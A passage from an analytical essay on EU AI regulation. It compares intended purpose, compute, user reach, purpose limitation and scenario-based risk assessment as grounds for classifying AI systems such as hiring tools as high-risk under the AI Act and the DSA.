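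The main weakness of using reach to assign risk to hiring tools is that it counts users, not the people they make decisions about. A recruitment tool with 2,000 corporate customers might rank five million applicants a year, but the applicants would not count towards the threshold because they never use the tool. The tool would probably not be a search engine or an online platform either.

A threshold based on user numbers also makes a provider's duties depend on its popularity. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, the Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, in May 2025, and the additional duties stopped four months later. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated on the same day as ChatGPT, is 1.6 million users above the threshold. ChatGPT is far above it, but a smaller assistant could gain or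 lose duties without changing its product.

### A purpose that binds later users

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would keep purpose as a ground for regulation but make it much harder to change. The principle of purpose limitation in EU data protection law already requires anyone who collects personal data to specify a purpose, and it restricts later uses that are incompatible with that purpose. The principle does not apply to anonymous data, and a model can be anonymous even if trained on medical records.

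They illustrate the gap with the example of researchers at a university hospital who want to improve psychiatric diagnosis. Patients volunteer their medical records and voice recordings, and the researchers train a model to predict conditions such as depression from speech. The hospital then sells the model to an insurance company, which uses it on recorded calls to its telephone hotline when assessing applicants. Alternatively, the insurer obtains the patients' anonymised recordings and trains its own model.

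The people most at risk are the callers, who may never have been patients at the hospital. Data protection law applies when the insurer analyses a caller's voice, but callers may have to consent to get insurance. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore want to intervene earlier, when one organisation transfers the model to another. Under their rule, anyone could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was originally collected. A company that trained a model on someone else's anonymised data would have to trace and prove those purposes. Any later owner of the hospital's model could use it only for medical care.

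The AI Act could already classify the insurer's system as high-risk, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The insurer would then have to test and document the system, but could keep using it. Purpose limitation would forbid the use, which seems right if patients gave their data to help other patients. It would also protect callers even when the model is accurate, whereas the high-risk requirements mainly guard against bad models.

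It is doubtful whether a general-purpose model could comply with the rule. Its training data might include recipes, court judgments, computer code and arguments about football, and few of the writers meant their work to train AI. If the writers' purposes counted, hardly any use of the model would match them all, and training it would be illegal. If the purpose of the company that gathered the text counted instead, the company could say that it wanted to train a general-purpose model, and the rule would permit almost everything.

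A list of forbidden purposes would be more practical. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier mention the proposed law on a European Health Data Space, which listed permitted reasons for reusing health data, such as monitoring public health, and prohibited ones, such as excluding people from an insurance contract. A general-purpose model could come with a similar list of prohibited purposes that applied to everyone who used or modified it. If the list included ranking job applicants, the employer in Case D would break the law by using the model for that. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, by contrast, the employer may continue if it takes on a provider's duties.

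The open-weight model in Case E is a harder test. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require its developer to assess possible later uses, including unintended ones, and to register the model if any were high-risk. Almost every capable language model can rank applicants, which is a high-risk use, so developers would have to register almost all of them. The developer would then have to wait for an authority's permission before publishing the weights. Instead of allowing publication, the authority could require "hosted access", in which people use the model through the developer's servers.

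Hosted access would let the developer refuse customers with a forbidden purpose, but customers could not run the model privately or modify it freely, and many people want open weights so that they can do both. If the authority allowed the developer to publish the weights, it would struggle to enforce the ban on those purposes, because nobody can observe what people do with a downloaded copy.

Even perfect enforcement of purpose limitation would not remove some of the risks of hiring tools. If an employer collected records of past hiring decisions to improve its hiring, it could train a model on them for that same purpose, and the model could still copy the recruiters' prejudices. Purpose limitation is most convincing for data that people give in confidence for a particular reason, such as medical records, and much less so for a large collection of web pages.

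### Concrete scenarios

Claudio Novelli and colleagues argue in *AI Risk Assessment* (2024) that the AI Act relies too heavily on broad areas of application and lacks a method for assessing risk in real situations. They adapt one from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which analyses risk as the interaction of several factors. The risk from flooding, for example, depends on the hazard itself, how many people live nearby, how badly a flood would affect them and whether anyone has built defences.

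For example, a warehouse operator might receive 1,000 applications, ask an AI assistant for the best 200, and interview those people.

| Determinant | Meaning | In the warehouse scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What could cause harm | The assistant marks down applicants with gaps in their employment |
| Exposure | Who could be affected | 100 of the applicants took a long parental leave |
| Vulnerability | How badly it would affect them | The warehouse is the only large employer nearby, and applicants do not know about the ranking |
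| Response | What people do to reduce the harm | A recruiter rereads rejected applications that show a gap |

If the assistant treated the 100 parents like everyone else, about 20 of them would get interviews. If it selects only 12, they lose eight interviews. If the recruiter's check restores three-quarters of these, the loss falls to two. The figures don't account for vulnerability, which makes each lost interview more serious here than in a city with many similar jobs.

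Novelli and colleagues add a proportionality test, which courts use to decide whether a measure justifies the harm it does to other interests. Part of the test is whether a less harmful measure would work equally well. If the operator could remove employment dates from the applications without making the ranking less accurate, it would be hard to defend keeping them, even if the harm were only two lost interviews. If removing the dates made the ranking less accurate, someone would have to weigh the gain in accuracy from keeping them against the unfairness to parents.

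Suppose another firm uses the same assistant but interviews all 1,000 applicants, using the ranking only to set the order of the interviews. Nobody loses an interview, so the risk is much lower. The AI Act's tiers would not reflect this difference, because a system intended for evaluating applicants is high-risk in both firms, and the exemption for minor tasks does not apply when the system profiles people.

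To be precise, the method needs facts that a provider does not have when it launches a product, such as which employers will interview everyone and where their applicants live. The provider could invent scenarios, but it would be tempted to choose reassuring ones, and a general-purpose assistant has far more possible scenarios than anyone could assess. The method is therefore better for working out how to manage a risk than for deciding which providers must manage it.

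Novelli and colleagues suggest uses of this kind, including internal risk management by deployers. Article 27 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. These deployers include public bodies and companies that use AI for credit scoring or health insurance, but not most private employers. If the duty were extended to employers that use AI to rank applicants, the people who know how the ranking affects interviews would do the assessment.

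### The case for keeping purpose

The alternatives differ as much in what an authority would have to find out as in which products they cover.

| Ground | What it catches | What it misses | What an authority must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Products sold for a sensitive use, however simple or obscure | Harms and uses that the provider does not intend | What the provider tells the market |
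| Capability | Powerful models that could cause large-scale harm | Weak systems that make important decisions | Training computation, and preferably test results |
| Reach and type of service | Harms that grow with the audience | Tools with few users that affect many other people | The number of users and the service's functions |
| A purpose fixed in advance | Reuse of data and models in new settings | Harm from a permitted use | The origin of the data and every later use |
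| Concrete scenarios | Differences between users of the same product | Scenarios that nobody thinks of | How each deployer uses the output, and whom it affects |

Without intended purpose as a criterion, the EU could miss risky systems such as a CV-ranking tool that a small company sells to 300 employers. If the tool used a modest model trained on data collected for hiring, it would fall far below the thresholds for computation and users, and it would satisfy purpose limitation. A scenario assessment might reveal a problem, but only if someone thought to carry one out. Under Annex III, the tool's intended purpose makes it high-risk as soon as the company offers it for ranking applicants.

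One of the main advantages of intended purpose is that it is known early. The amount of computation used to train a model is also known early, but it doesn't show which of the model's errors matter. A provider that has offered a product for hiring knows it should test whether the product treats men and women fairly, but it would have little idea where to begin if it knew only that training the model took 10^25 operations.

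Sellers also have a reason to be honest about a product's high-risk purpose, because they can't easily hide it from the authorities without also hiding it from buyers. They earn money by persuading customers that the product can do a job, so it is fair to make them show that it does that job safely. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier worry that providers will claim a harmless purpose to avoid the high-risk tier. A company that did this with a specialised product would lose sales, because recruiters, for example, are unlikely to buy a hiring tool described as a spelling checker.

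Their worry is much more serious for a general-purpose assistant. Recruiters already know it can rank applicants, so its provider can attract them without mentioning hiring. The argument from honest selling therefore works for these products only if the law attaches consequences to broad claims, as the Commission does in its draft guidelines. Even then, intended purpose would not cover an agent that starts screening applicants while clearing an inbox, or a chatbot that makes some users lonelier.

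### Using several grounds together

The EU can cover some of these gaps while still using intended purpose to assign risk, because several grounds can apply to one product. If the assistant in Case A used a model above the compute threshold and had 60 million monthly search users in the EU, its provider would have systemic-risk duties for the model, DSA duties for the service once the Commission designated it, and high-risk duties because the assistant's purpose includes hiring. If the provider then excluded every high-risk use and made the assistant refuse such requests, only the high-risk duties would stop applying.

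Duties under the AI Act and the DSA would partly overlap. Lena-Maria Boswald of the think tank Interface told AFP that OpenAI already has risk-management duties under the AI Act but that the DSA "could widen the scope". Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to limit duplication. If a model is part of a service that the Commission has designated under the DSA, its provider is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. This presumption makes sense for risks to elections, which both laws address. But it should not excuse a provider from testing a hiring function for bias, since an assessment of a search engine's effects on society could easily overlook that bias.

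Scenario assessment fits within the existing high-risk duties, because providers already have to identify how their products could cause harm. Purpose limitation is harder to add. A general version would conflict with laws that allow general-purpose models and encourage open-source development. A narrower version could cover models trained on data that people gave for a specific purpose, such as health records. It would forbid the insurer from using the hospital's model, but the AI Act's ordinary rules would still apply to an insurer that built a similar model from data it had collected for that use.
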